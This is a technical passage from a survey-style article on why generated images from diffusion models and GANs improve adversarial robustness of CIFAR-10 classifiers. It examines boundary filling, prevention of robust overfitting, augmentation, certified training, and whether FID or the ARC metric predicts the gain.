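BigGAN and VDVAE were also at a disadvantage. For these two generators, Gowal and colleagues drew five million images and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest, but they didn't filter the DDPM images. High-scoring images are probably more typical of their class and more alike, so the filter may have reduced coverage.

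### What a point near the boundary can do

Filling gaps should matter most near class boundaries, where a small perturbation can change the predicted class. A one-dimensional example shows both the benefit and the risk. Suppose negatives are spread evenly from −4 to −0.5 and positives from 0.5 to 4, and an attacker can move any point by up to 0.5. A boundary at 0 then gives 100% accuracy with or without an attack.

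Our training set has negatives at −3.6 and −1.8, and its lowest positive is at 0.8. A nearest-neighbor rule puts the boundary halfway between −1.8 and 0.8, at −0.5. This boundary still classifies every point correctly without an attack, but an attacker can now push the negatives between −1 and −0.5 across it.

We then add one generated point, either in the gap near the boundary or deep inside the negative class.

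| Added point | Label | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 100% | 92.9% |
| −0.9 | right | 100% | 99.3% |
| −0.9 | wrong | 87.9% | 80.7% |
| −3 | right | 100% | 92.9% |
| −3 | wrong | 87.1% | 65.7% |

With the right label, the point at −0.9 moves the boundary to −0.05 and removes almost all the errors under attack. Accuracy without an attack doesn't change because it was already perfect. Generated images could therefore help adversarial training even when they do little for ordinary training.

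With the wrong label, the point at −0.9 moves the boundary to −1.35 and lowers accuracy under attack by about twice as much as the right label raises it. Adding the point therefore raises expected accuracy under attack only if its label is right at least about 65% of the time. This threshold depends on the numbers in the example, but it shows why generated images can help even when many of their labels are wrong.

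A correct label for the point at −3 can't help, because nearby training points already determine the class there. A wrong label does even more damage there than near the boundary, since it creates a pocket of errors that the attacker can reach from both sides. But an ordinary classifier will rarely mislabel such a typical point. It is more likely to make mistakes near the boundary, where a correct label also helps most.

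In a real image space, the boundary is a surface with thousands of dimensions, and one image determines only a small patch of it. Training can improve one patch while worsening another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured this on CIFAR-10 by computing how a single step of adversarial training moves the boundary relative to each training image. Correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary are vulnerable because an attacker can push them across it. The training step moved the boundary closer to about 29% of these images.

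A loss that gives more weight to images closer to the class boundary improved robustness over existing methods. This supports the idea that images near the boundary are especially valuable. However, the result comes from original training images with reliable labels, so it doesn't show that generated images near the boundary would be as useful.

### Which generated images to keep

A generator can produce far more images than a classifier needs, so researchers can choose which ones to keep. If the robustness gain comes from images near class boundaries, keeping those should work better than keeping images that are easy to classify. Most published selection rules don't favor images near the boundaries.

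Wang and colleagues favor easy images when they build their set of one million. Their filter keeps only the highest-scoring fifth of each class, which probably removes many images near the class boundary along with wrongly labeled ones. This filter doesn't seem essential, since robust accuracy was 64.05% with five million unfiltered images and 63.35% with the filtered million. The larger set could hide some harm from removing the filter, but the images that the filter would reject clearly don't ruin the result.

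Wang and colleagues suggest that some EDM images are hard to classify robustly and that these help. Their evidence is that accuracy on the training images falls as the generated set grows, while test accuracy rises. But this would also happen if the new images were no harder than the photographs, because a large set is harder for a network to memorize than a small one.

Sehwag and colleagues select for realism. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both. They keep the generated images that the discriminator least confidently identifies as generated after the attack, and report better results than with randomly chosen images. The selection rule does not directly depend on class, so it could keep a realistic image of either a typical cat or something between a cat and a dog.

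A third approach changes how the diffusion model draws images. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, argue that generated classes should be easier to tell apart than real ones. In their theoretical model, the two real classes are Gaussian clouds centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the generated classes are centered at $c\mu$ and $-c\mu$. A larger $c$ moves the classes apart and leaves fewer points between them. With $n$ real examples in $d$ dimensions and a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon$, they prove under certain assumptions that an average robust error of at most 0.1% requires no more than about

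$$\tilde n = \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

generated examples. Doubling the separation halves this number.

In a simulation with 100 dimensions, a classifier trained on ten generated examples had 65.57% robust accuracy at $c=1$ and 76.03% at $c=1.5$, compared with 68.43% for one trained on ten real examples. At $c=1.5$, the generated examples worked better than real ones even though they came from a distorted distribution. This seems to contradict both the first explanation and the idea that generated images help by filling class boundaries.

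But the simulation relies on the true $\mu$, which wouldn't be available in practice. The generated classes are centered on multiples of it, so stretching them makes the right direction easier to estimate. A generator fitted to the training set provides only an estimate of $\mu$, and stretching a wrong estimate doesn't correct it. The classifier in this model also averages the labeled examples, so points far from the boundary influence it at least as much as points close to it, while deep networks can respond very differently.

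To apply the idea to images, Ouyang and colleagues add an extra term to the noise prediction at every step of the diffusion process:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell_{\mathrm{contrast}}$$

The contrastive loss $\ell_{\mathrm{contrast}}$ is high when images in the same batch have similar features in a trained network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. The comparison covers guided and unguided images from DDPM and from DDIM, a faster sampler for the same kind of model. The table shows the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

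| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM, guided | DDPM | DDPM, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | 58.28% | 58.62% |
| 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | 59.03% | 59.74% |

Guidance changes robust accuracy by −0.12 to +0.71 points. The standard deviations range from 0.06 to 0.28, so several of these differences could be noise. By comparison, adding 50,000 unguided images to the training set raised robust accuracy by almost 6 points, from 50.42%.

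The small gains from guidance may come from more varied images rather than from clearer separation between classes. Most versions of the contrastive loss push all images in a batch apart, including those of the same class. In a two-dimensional test with Gaussian classes, these versions spread each class into a ring, and only the version that used class labels clearly separated the classes.

The appendix of the same paper has the most direct comparison of easy and hard images. Ouyang and colleagues applied three selection rules to their guided images. One keeps the images whose label an ordinary classifier predicts with the most confidence. The other two keep the images that produce the largest gradients, either in the ordinary loss or in the loss under attack. A large gradient usually means the image is hard to classify.

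| Images kept | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most certain label | 53.91% | 55.79% | 56.84% |
| Largest gradient, ordinary loss | 49.47% | 55.17% | 57.11% |
| Largest gradient, loss under attack | 55.23% | 55.42% | 57.18% |

With 50,000 images, selecting those that are difficult under attack gave the best result, and selecting those that are difficult without an attack gave by far the worst. The worst rule led to a clean accuracy of 80.41%, lower than the 81.98% that the network reached without generated images. This is likely because an image with a large ordinary loss often has a wrong label or shows nothing recognizable, while an image with a large loss only under attack can be a clear picture that lies close to the robust classifier's boundary.

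This fits the one-dimensional example, in which a point near the boundary is useful only if its label is reliable. But the evidence is thin, because the appendix doesn't report variation between runs and the advantage of images that are difficult under attack disappears at 200,000 images. At a million, all three rules are within 0.34 points of one another.

The paper's measurements also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The results for the most certain labels have the same clean accuracies as the guided DDIM results in the main comparison, but their robust accuracies are about 2.5 to 3 points lower. The appendix's somewhat stricter test probably doesn't explain the gap, since two similar tests differed by at most 0.13 points on the CIFAR-10 models of Gowal and colleagues. The results for the three rules can therefore be compared with one another but not with the main results.

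### Measuring the density near class boundaries

The claim that diffusion models fill class boundaries needs evidence that their images lie there, and it's unclear whether anyone has measured this. Gowal and colleagues measured how close generated images are to photographs, but not how close they are to a boundary. Ouyang and colleagues compared rules for selecting images by the accuracy of the final classifier. This shows how the selected images affect accuracy, but not how many images of each kind the generator produces.

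A direct measurement could use FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, which Xu, Sun and colleagues use to find the nearest point on the boundary for each image. Running it on generated images and test photographs would show which set has a larger share within 8/255 of the boundary. The comparison would need test photographs because adversarial training has already pushed the boundary away from many of the training photographs. People would also have to check the labels of the closest generated images, since a classifier's labels are least reliable near the boundary.

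## Third explanation: generated images keep the classifier from overfitting

The third explanation depends much less on what the generated images show. Adversarial training on 50,000 photographs leads to robust overfitting, and adding many images that the network has rarely or never seen prevents it. On this view, generated images are a regularizer, which means they make it harder for the network to fit its training set exactly.

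Comparing real and generated images makes this explanation plausible. Robust overfitting disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, and also when Wang and colleagues added 500,000 EDM images. A WRN-28-10 reached 63.05% robust accuracy with the photographs and 62.77% with the generated images. The photographs contain new information, and the model using them trained for twice as many epochs, but its accuracy was only 0.28 points higher. The new information may hardly matter once there are enough images, or EDM images may be nearly as good as these photographs, which have pseudo-labels and don't match CIFAR-10 exactly.

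### How a network memorizes attacked images

A network can overfit during adversarial training even though each image is attacked afresh every time and the network almost never sees the same input twice. All the perturbed versions of a photograph lie in the same small box around it, so the network only has to learn 50,000 boxes. A WRN-28-10 has about 720 weights per photograph. In Wang and colleagues' run without generated images, the training loss approached zero. They report a final gap of nearly 60 points between training and test robust accuracy, but their test accuracy of 46.47% under a 40-step PGD attack allows a gap of at most 54 points.

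To see what repetition does, let $R(\theta)$ be the average worst-case loss over all the images that a source could supply, and $\hat R_n(\theta)$ the average over the $n$ images in the training set. If a training step uses a new image, its expected gradient is $\nabla R(\theta)$, so on average the step also helps with other new images. If the network goes through the same $n$ images again and again, the average gradient is

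$$\nabla \hat R_n(\theta) = \nabla R(\theta) + \nabla\big(\hat R_n(\theta) - R(\theta)\big)$$

The last term pulls the weights towards fitting these particular images. Once the training loss is close to zero, the left side is nearly zero too, so the two terms on the right nearly cancel. The network could still get better at new images, but the gradient no longer moves the weights in that direction. For generated images, $R$ is the loss over the generator's distribution, so an unlimited supply of them removes the pull towards individual images but doesn't correct the generator's own errors.

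This explains why progress stops but not why test accuracy falls, and the cause of the fall is still disputed. One plausible reason is that the network fits the last difficult photographs by making exceptions for them. In training without attacks, an exception can be a tiny region around one photograph that contains no test images. In training with attacks, it has to cover the whole box, and bending the class boundary that far may bring it close enough to other images for an attack to push them across. In Wang and colleagues' run, clean accuracy fell by only 1.96 points between the best epoch and the last, while robust accuracy fell by 9.08.

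### Robust accuracy by number of generated images

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM images. When a run used generated images, they made up 70% of its training samples, or about 14 million draws including repeats, so each image was repeated less often when the set was larger.

| Generated images | Uses of each generated image | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch |
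|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
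| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With 50,000 generated images, robust overfitting still occurs. Robust accuracy peaks before the middle of the run and then falls by almost 7 points. With 200,000 images the fall is less than a point, and with 500,000 it disappears. Going from 500,000 to 50 million images adds only 1.74 points to the final accuracy. Wang and colleagues think the network is too small to make use of the rest.

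The filtering of the one-million set can't explain the main pattern, since most of the change happens below one million.

The table also shows that a small generated set helps only a little. At the best epoch, 50,000 generated images add 1.34 points and a million add 8.98. Ouyang and colleagues gained much more from 50,000 images, but they started from a weaker baseline.

### Splitting the gain in two

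Without generated images, the network finishes training at 45.29% robust accuracy. With a million, it finishes at 63.50%, which is 18.21 points higher. Early stopping alone would recover 9.08 of those points but not the other 9.13, because the network without generated images reached 54.37% at its best epoch.

Gowal and colleagues' baseline, like most in this literature, already uses early stopping, so preventing the decline late in training can't account for the usual gain of 6 to 9 points.

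But the second half may still come partly from regularization. Early stopping avoids the damage from overfitting by discarding most of the run. The best epoch was the 91st of 400, when a cosine schedule still has the learning rate near its maximum. Robust accuracy usually jumps when the learning rate drops, because smaller steps let the weights settle. With enough fresh images, the network can train through the low-learning-rate phase without starting to memorize the training set.

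The schedule alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In Rebuffi and colleagues' baseline, the learning rate drops tenfold two thirds of the way through training. Overfitting sets in shortly afterwards, so early stopping can keep the accuracy gained just after the drop. This baseline reached 54.44%, almost the same as Wang and colleagues' 54.37%. If regularization explains the second half, the benefit must come from being able to continue training at a low learning rate, not just from reaching one.

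### Longer training

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of epochs, with a batch size of 2,048 and 20% real images in the runs that included generated images.

| Epochs | No generated images, best epoch | No generated images, last epoch | 20 million, best epoch | 20 million, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.57% | 44.89% | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 800 | 53.13% | 44.58% | 65.66% | 65.63% |
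| 1,200 | – | – | 66.31% | 66.60% |
| 1,600 | – | – | 67.14% | 67.10% |
| 2,000 | – | – | 67.22% | 67.17% |
| 2,400 | – | – | 67.31% | 67.30% |

Doubling the training time doesn't help a network trained without generated images, even with early stopping. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rises from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400, although most of the improvement comes before epoch 1,600.

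In the longest run, each photograph appears about 480 times, compared with 400 times in the 400-epoch run without generated images, where robust accuracy ends at 44.89%. So repeating the photographs isn't harmful in itself. The harm seems to depend on how much of each batch the network can memorize, and in the longest run 80% of each batch consists of generated images that appear only about five times each.

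### Varying only repetition

The cleanest test would draw all the images from one distribution and change only how often each one appears. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) ran this test for ordinary training in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They drew 6 million images from a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10 and labeled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They trained one copy of each network on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs and another on 5 million for one epoch, with the same number of steps and the same learning rates.

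The two copies performed almost equally well on new images from the same DDPM, even though one had trained on a hundred times as many different images. Performance was measured by soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The result held for networks ranging from simple fully connected ones to modern convolutional ones. For 500 randomly designed convolutional networks, the two copies' soft errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. Training stopped when the copy with repeated images reached 1% error on its own training set, since it had almost nothing left to learn after that.

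Repetition appears to do far more harm in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues' runs with 50,000 and 500,000 generated images use the same generator and the same real share. With the smaller set, each generated image is repeated ten times as often, and the final robust accuracy is 13.92 points lower. The two experiments don't match exactly, because Wang and colleagues' batches also contain photographs and their runs continue long after the network has started to overfit. Comparing the runs at their best epochs mostly removes the second problem, and the difference is still 7.05 points.

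Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the two copies can differ a lot when test error doesn't fall steadily during training, as happens in robust overfitting.

Their explanation of why more data helps also fits the robustness results. They find that a larger training set mainly delays the point at which the network has fitted it, so the network keeps improving for longer. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the best epoch moves from 91 to 171, 274, 365 and 395 as the generated set grows.

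None of this shows whether generated images help by reducing overfitting or by filling gaps in the training data. In a run of fixed length, repeating images less often means using more distinct ones, which also cover more of the image space.

### Why ordinary training gains so little

Before 2021, researchers had little reason to expect generated images to help. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, many believed that classifiers trained on generated images could not match those trained on the original data. In one ImageNet experiment, BigGAN images had improved ordinary training by only 0.2%, even under a lenient measure that counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the classifier's top five guesses.

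If generated images mainly prevent overfitting, they should help ordinary training little, because it suffers little from repeating the same images, and the generator's errors still do harm. A WRN-28-10 trained on 50,000 of Nakkiran and colleagues' DDPM images reached 91.2% on the CIFAR-10 test set, while the same type of network trained on the 50,000 photographs reached 96.15% in Wang and colleagues' work. The training settings may differ, but a generated image is clearly less useful than a photograph for ordinary training.

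A robust classifier also has much more room to improve than an ordinary one. An ordinary classifier with 96.15% accuracy can gain at most 3.85 points. A robust classifier at 54.37% fails on almost half of the test images, so even imperfect generated images can help it a great deal.

In the linear models of Xing and colleagues, the best robust weights depend on the distribution of the inputs, unlike the best non-robust weights. A good generator captures that distribution, which suggests another reason generated images help, unrelated to memorization. Xing's *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* extends the analysis of the same recipe to two-layer networks, which are still much simpler than a WRN-28-10. This explanation and the one based on memorization could both be true.

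### Augmentation and weight averaging

If regularization explains the gain, other regularizers should provide some of it without a generator. Earlier attempts with stronger data augmentation had failed, but *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal et al., 2021) showed that augmentation helps if the final classifier uses a running average of the weights.

The table shows the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on the original images only, with early stopping in every case.

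| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| random shifts | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

Random shifts are so common that papers treat them as part of the baseline. But without weight averaging, they add 11.39 points, a larger gain than a million generated images add later. The shifts provide no evidence beyond the 50,000 photographs, only the assumption that shifting an image doesn't change its class.

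CutMix's patched images don't help without weight averaging, but with it they beat random shifts by 3.06 points. Averaging the weights seems to help because it works like combining several classifiers, which is most useful when the classifiers are equally good but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from a single CutMix run. On the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made. The snapshots also had about the same robust accuracy, because CutMix had prevented robust overfitting.

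With random shifts alone, later snapshots got worse, so averaging over many of them did harm. The best setting kept 99.25% of the old average at each update, which averages over roughly the last 130 updates, or a little more than one epoch. With CutMix, a longer average was always better.

### Whether augmentation and generated images do the same work

CutMix and generated images each help on their own, but for the smaller network, using both helps less than the sum of their separate gains. The next table shows how many points of robust accuracy CutMix adds compared with random shifts, using results from Rebuffi and colleagues.

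| Images added to the training set | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| none | +3.06 | +2.90 |
| 1 million DDPM images | 0.00 | +0.62 |
| 500,000 outside photographs | −0.99 | +0.68 |

Wang and colleagues also found no benefit from stronger augmentation when they trained a WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images. Basic shifts and flips gave 63.35%, and five other augmentations gave 62.81% to 63.30%. One of these, IDBH, was a recent method designed specifically for adversarial training. Some of the differences are within the noise of 0.12 points, but CutMix and AutoAugment were clearly worse than the basic augmentation.

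Any large supply of useful images seems to make augmentation redundant. Outside photographs, like generated images, make CutMix useless or harmful for the smaller network, and photographs clearly do more than regularize. The same effect with generated images therefore doesn't show that they only regularize. CutMix's patched pictures also take up capacity that the network could use for realistic ones, which would explain why the larger network still benefits a little from CutMix.

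Other regularizers still help when the classifier trains on extra images. Weight averaging improves robust accuracy even after adding 500,000 outside photographs has eliminated overfitting. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability, raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% in Wang and colleagues' runs with a million EDM images.

CutMix gives a rough estimate of how much regularization contributes. It adds 3.06 points, about half of the 6.29-point gain from DDPM images and about a third of the almost 9-point gain from EDM images. If CutMix works purely as a regularizer, regularization can provide at least this much of the gain without a generator. The estimate could be too high, because CutMix also combines pictures in new ways, which may fill gaps in the training data. It could also be too low, because a million generated images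 may regularize more strongly than CutMix.

### Certified training

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) tested generated images in a setting with almost no robust overfitting. It used networks whose scores can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. If the top score is far enough ahead of the second, no allowed perturbation can reverse their order, so robustness is guaranteed without running an attack or using random sampling.

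They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and the EDM images from Wang and colleagues, with real images making up a share of 0.3. The first four rows of the table allow changes of up to 8/255 per color value, and the last two allow changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255. Each result with generated images is the best of those from sets of 1, 5 and 10 million generated images.

| Network | Epochs | Certified accuracy without | Certified accuracy with | Gain in points |
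|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet with dropout | 3,000 | 39.72% | 41.32% | 1.60 |
| SortNet without dropout | 3,000 | 37.44% | 41.71% | 4.27 |
| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 36.50% | 41.78% | 5.28 |
| $\ell_\infty$-dist Net | 1,600 | 34.00% | 37.53% | 3.53 |
| LOT, large | 600 | 64.39% | 69.05% | 4.66 |
| GloroNet, large | 2,400 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.91 |

Certified accuracy at the last epoch was always within 0.5 points of the best epoch, so these gains don't come from preventing a late decline. But the networks did overfit in the ordinary sense, with higher accuracy on training images than on test images. Altstidl and colleagues found that this gap, measured on clean images before adding any generated ones, predicts the gain fairly well. The fitted lines of gain against gap had similar slopes for the four kinds of network but different heights. The gap can therefore predict how the gain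 differs between versions of one network, but not how much an unfamiliar network will gain.

The relationship is clearest in SortNet. Dropout is a regularizer that switches off random parts of a network during training. Removing it widened the gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points, and the gain from generated images rose from 1.60 to 4.27. Dropout added 2.28 points when the network was trained without generated images. The best network trained with generated images had no dropout, but its lead of about half a point is no larger than the differences a new random seed can cause.

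Part of the correlation is almost automatic. A network that overfits more starts from a lower accuracy, so it gains more if all versions end at about the same accuracy. They do, which is a sign that generated images replace the missing regularization.

The amount of training mattered more than the number of images. With 5 million generated images, the large LOT network's score rose from 67.47% after 200 epochs to 69.05% after 600. Without generated images, it fell from 64.53% to 64.39%. Using 10 million images instead of 5 million generally made little difference.

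LOT and SortNet improved in different ways, which complicates the explanation. LOT classified more test images correctly, but the distances over which its answers were certified hardly changed. SortNet's clean accuracy stayed about the same, while its certified distances grew. The gap in clean accuracy therefore predicted SortNet's gain, even though that gain didn't come from better clean accuracy.

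### Where freshness is not enough

Preventing overfitting doesn't guarantee a more robust classifier. In Rebuffi and colleagues' runs without weight averaging, mixup and CutMix both stopped robust accuracy from declining late in training. But accuracy with mixup stayed below what early stopping achieves with random shifts, and accuracy with CutMix only matched it. Training with generated images gives much higher robust accuracy, so the images must do more than prevent the late decline.

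Generated images don't always prevent overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 separately with a million images from each of three generators, without weight averaging. Only the DDPM images kept robust accuracy stable after the learning rate dropped. Robust accuracy still declined with images from BigGAN or VDVAE, even though the network had just as many new images.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the weaker generators. Rebuffi and colleagues chose the share of real photographs separately for each generator to maximize robust accuracy. If the best mixture for BigGAN or VDVAE contained more photographs, the network saw each one more often and could memorize it more easily. BigGAN and VDVAE images also tend to resemble one another, so learning a million of them may take little more capacity than learning a much smaller set. Even if generated images act only as a regularizer,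 they have to be varied enough to be hard to memorize and realistic enough to be worth mixing in at a high share.

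## Which properties of a generator predict the gain

A million EDM images raise the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by almost 9 points, while a million VDVAE images raise it by about 1. The surest way to compare generators is to train a robust classifier on images from each, but that takes a lot of compute. FID, the usual alternative, takes less because it is computed from the images alone. It predicts robust accuracy well across different settings of one diffusion model, but badly across different kinds of generator.

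### FID within one diffusion model

A diffusion model can generate an image in a few large steps or many small ones. Using fewer steps is faster but less accurate, so changing the number of steps changes the image quality while the network and its training data stay the same. Wang and colleagues generated sets of a million EDM images with between 5 and 40 steps and trained a WRN-28-10 on each set. They did this once with a class-conditional EDM and once with an unconditional one.

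| Steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.477 | 62.81% | 2.637 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.848 | 63.24% | 1.998 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.824 | 63.35% | 1.963 | 62.45% |
| 25 | 1.843 | 63.31% | 1.977 | 62.40% |
| 30 | 1.861 | 63.25% | 1.992 | 62.33% |
| 35 | 1.874 | 63.13% | 2.003 | 62.37% |
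| 40 | 1.883 | 63.03% | 2.011 | 62.24% |

In both columns, 20 steps give the lowest FID and the highest robust accuracy. Between 15 and 40 steps, the class-conditional results span only 0.32 points, yet the setting with the lower FID has the higher robust accuracy in 14 of the 15 possible pairs. For the unconditional model, this holds in 13 of 15. Repeated runs vary by about 0.12 points, so chance could explain the order of any single pair but is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

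FID predicts the size of a difference in robust accuracy much less well. Going from 5 to 10 steps lowers the class-conditional FID by 33 and adds 5.03 points of robust accuracy, or 0.15 points per unit of FID. Going from 10 to 20 steps lowers it by only 0.65 but adds 0.54 points, or about 0.8 per unit. The five-step accuracies are probably a little too high, because AutoAttack should find at least as many errors as the weaker 40-step PGD attack, which gave lower accuracies of 57.33% and 56.92%.

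Changing the sampling method has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues drew images from a 2021 unconditional diffusion model in three ways that took about the same time. With the original sampler, the FID was 10.06 and robust accuracy was 60.53%. A more accurate numerical method lowered the FID to 4.03 and raised robust accuracy to 61.29%. Adding EDM's noise schedule lowered the FID to 2.98 and raised robust accuracy to 61.46%.

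Some evidence suggests that FID also predicts the gain for close relatives of EDM. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss that describes the images only by their number and FID. It predicted the loss for images from PFGM++, a newer generator related to diffusion models, which they had left out of the fit. This was a fairly easy test because the FID of the PFGM++ images, 1.76, fell between two values used in the fit, 1.65 and 1.82. The fit became poor when they included the five-step EDM images.

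The same improvement in FID can raise robust accuracy by very different amounts on different datasets. Replacing DDPM with EDM lowered FID by about 3.5 on both CIFAR-100 (5.58 to 2.09) and SVHN (4.89 to 1.39). With a million generated images and a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 4.84 points on CIFAR-100 (30.81% to 35.65%) but only 0.95 points on SVHN (60.90% to 61.85%). Better labels probably account for part of the larger gain, since many of the earlier pseudo-labels on CIFAR-100 were wrong. FID also uses Inception features learned from photographs of objects, so it may be a poorer measure of image quality for the house numbers in SVHN.

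### FID across kinds of generator

Most alternatives to diffusion models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), such as BigGAN and the StyleGAN models. A GAN turns random numbers into an image in a single pass and is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real.

In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15), but its images led to lower robust accuracy (58.17% against 60.73%). They tuned the share of real images separately for each generator, so a poor choice of mixture can't explain the result.

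FID did better at predicting clean accuracy in the same experiments. At the best mixture for each generator, StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy by 3.45 points, DDPM images by 2.05 and BigGAN images by 1.27, while VDVAE images didn't raise it. This is also the order of their FIDs. StyleGAN2 therefore seems to have produced training images that were good for ordinary classification but less useful for adversarial robustness.

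The mismatch between FID and robust accuracy is even larger across papers. Five-step EDM images have a far worse FID than BigGAN images (35.54 against 13.78), but training with them gave higher robust accuracy (57.78% against 55.99%). Both results come from a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with a million filtered images, and the two papers' baselines without generated images differ by less than 0.1 points. Some training details, such as batch size, differ, but they are unlikely to explain why the images with the worse FID gave higher accuracy.

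Part of the problem is that FID combines two kinds of error in one number. A generator can score badly because its images look wrong or because they are too much alike. When Gowal and colleagues filtered the VDVAE and BigGAN images, VDVAE's FID improved from 36.88 to 26.44, probably because filtering removed unrecognizable images, but BigGAN's worsened from 11.07 to 13.78, probably because filtering reduced variety.

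### Why StyleGAN images did not help in one experiment

Sehwag and colleagues found a much wider gap between StyleGAN and DDPM. With 10 million images from each, a WRN-34-10 reached 52.5% robust accuracy with StyleGAN and 60.6% with DDPM. Without generated images, it reached 53.1%, so the StyleGAN images seem to have slightly reduced robustness, even though clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.0%.

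The 0.6-point difference may not reflect real harm, because it is only about one and a half times the standard deviation that Gowal and colleagues measured between baseline runs, and the 53.1% model comes from an earlier paper with its own training setup. But StyleGAN2 images added 3.73 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, so the lack of any gain still needs an explanation.

The weight given to real images may matter. Sehwag and colleagues gave real images a weight of 0.4 in the loss because it worked best in their search, while Gowal and colleagues found that the best share of real images depends on the generator. If StyleGAN images work best at a lower weight, giving generated images a weight of 0.6 could cancel their benefit.

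The studies also labeled their generated images differently. Sehwag and colleagues used a class-conditional StyleGAN and labeled each image with the class they had requested. They labeled the DDPM images with LaNet, an ordinary classifier that is 99.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. Gowal and colleagues appear to have used an ordinary classifier to label the images from all their generators, including StyleGAN2. If StyleGAN sometimes generates an image of the wrong class, only Sehwag and colleagues' StyleGAN setup would train the robust classifier on the resulting wrong label.

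Selecting the most realistic images explains little of the gain. Sehwag and colleagues kept the 10 million most realistic of 15 million DDPM images, but this added only about 0.5 points on average over randomly chosen images.

GANs sometimes do almost as well as diffusion models. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Sehwag and colleagues compared DDPM with StyleFormer, a GAN built from a transformer. Robust accuracy was 60.2% for the baseline, 63.1% with StyleFormer images, and 63.4% with DDPM images. Neither generator used class labels, so a classifier labeled both sets of images. Faces are also less varied than the CIFAR-10 classes, so a GAN's lack of variety may matter less.

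### How ARC works

Sehwag and colleagues proposed ARC because FID had failed to identify DDPM as the best generator. ARC uses a discriminator, but an ordinary discriminator separates real from generated images too accurately to be useful for comparing generators. A ResNet-18 did so with 98.3% accuracy for DDPM and at least 99.6% for each of six GANs.

A discriminator's success at telling generated images from real ones may depend on faint patterns in the pixel values that have little to do with what an image shows. A tiny perturbation could erase such a pattern or add it to a real photograph. Patterns that faint probably matter little for adversarial training, which already lets every color value move by up to 8 steps. ARC therefore measures how well a discriminator can do when an attacker can perturb both kinds of image.

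For a discriminator $\sigma$ and a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$, its accuracy under attack is

$$A_\varepsilon(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\sigma(x')=\text{real for all }x'\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }x\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal D}}\big[\sigma(x')=\text{generated for all }x'\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }x\big]$$

ARC is the area between the best achievable accuracy and one half:

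$$\mathrm{ARC}(\mathcal D,\hat{\mathcal D})=\int_0^\infty\Big(\max_\sigma A_\varepsilon(\sigma)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

A discriminator that labels every image "real" is right half the time under any attack, so the best accuracy never falls below one half. The area is smaller when the best accuracy falls to that level faster.

In practice, Sehwag and colleagues computed ARC for each generator as follows:

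1. Draw a million images and set aside 10,000 of them, together with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for validation.
2. Choose a perturbation limit and adversarially train a ResNet-18 to tell the remaining generated images from the CIFAR-10 training images.
3. Attack the validation images within the same limit, measure the discriminator's accuracy, and subtract one half.
4. Repeat this with a new discriminator for each of several limits, plot the results, and compute the area under the curve.

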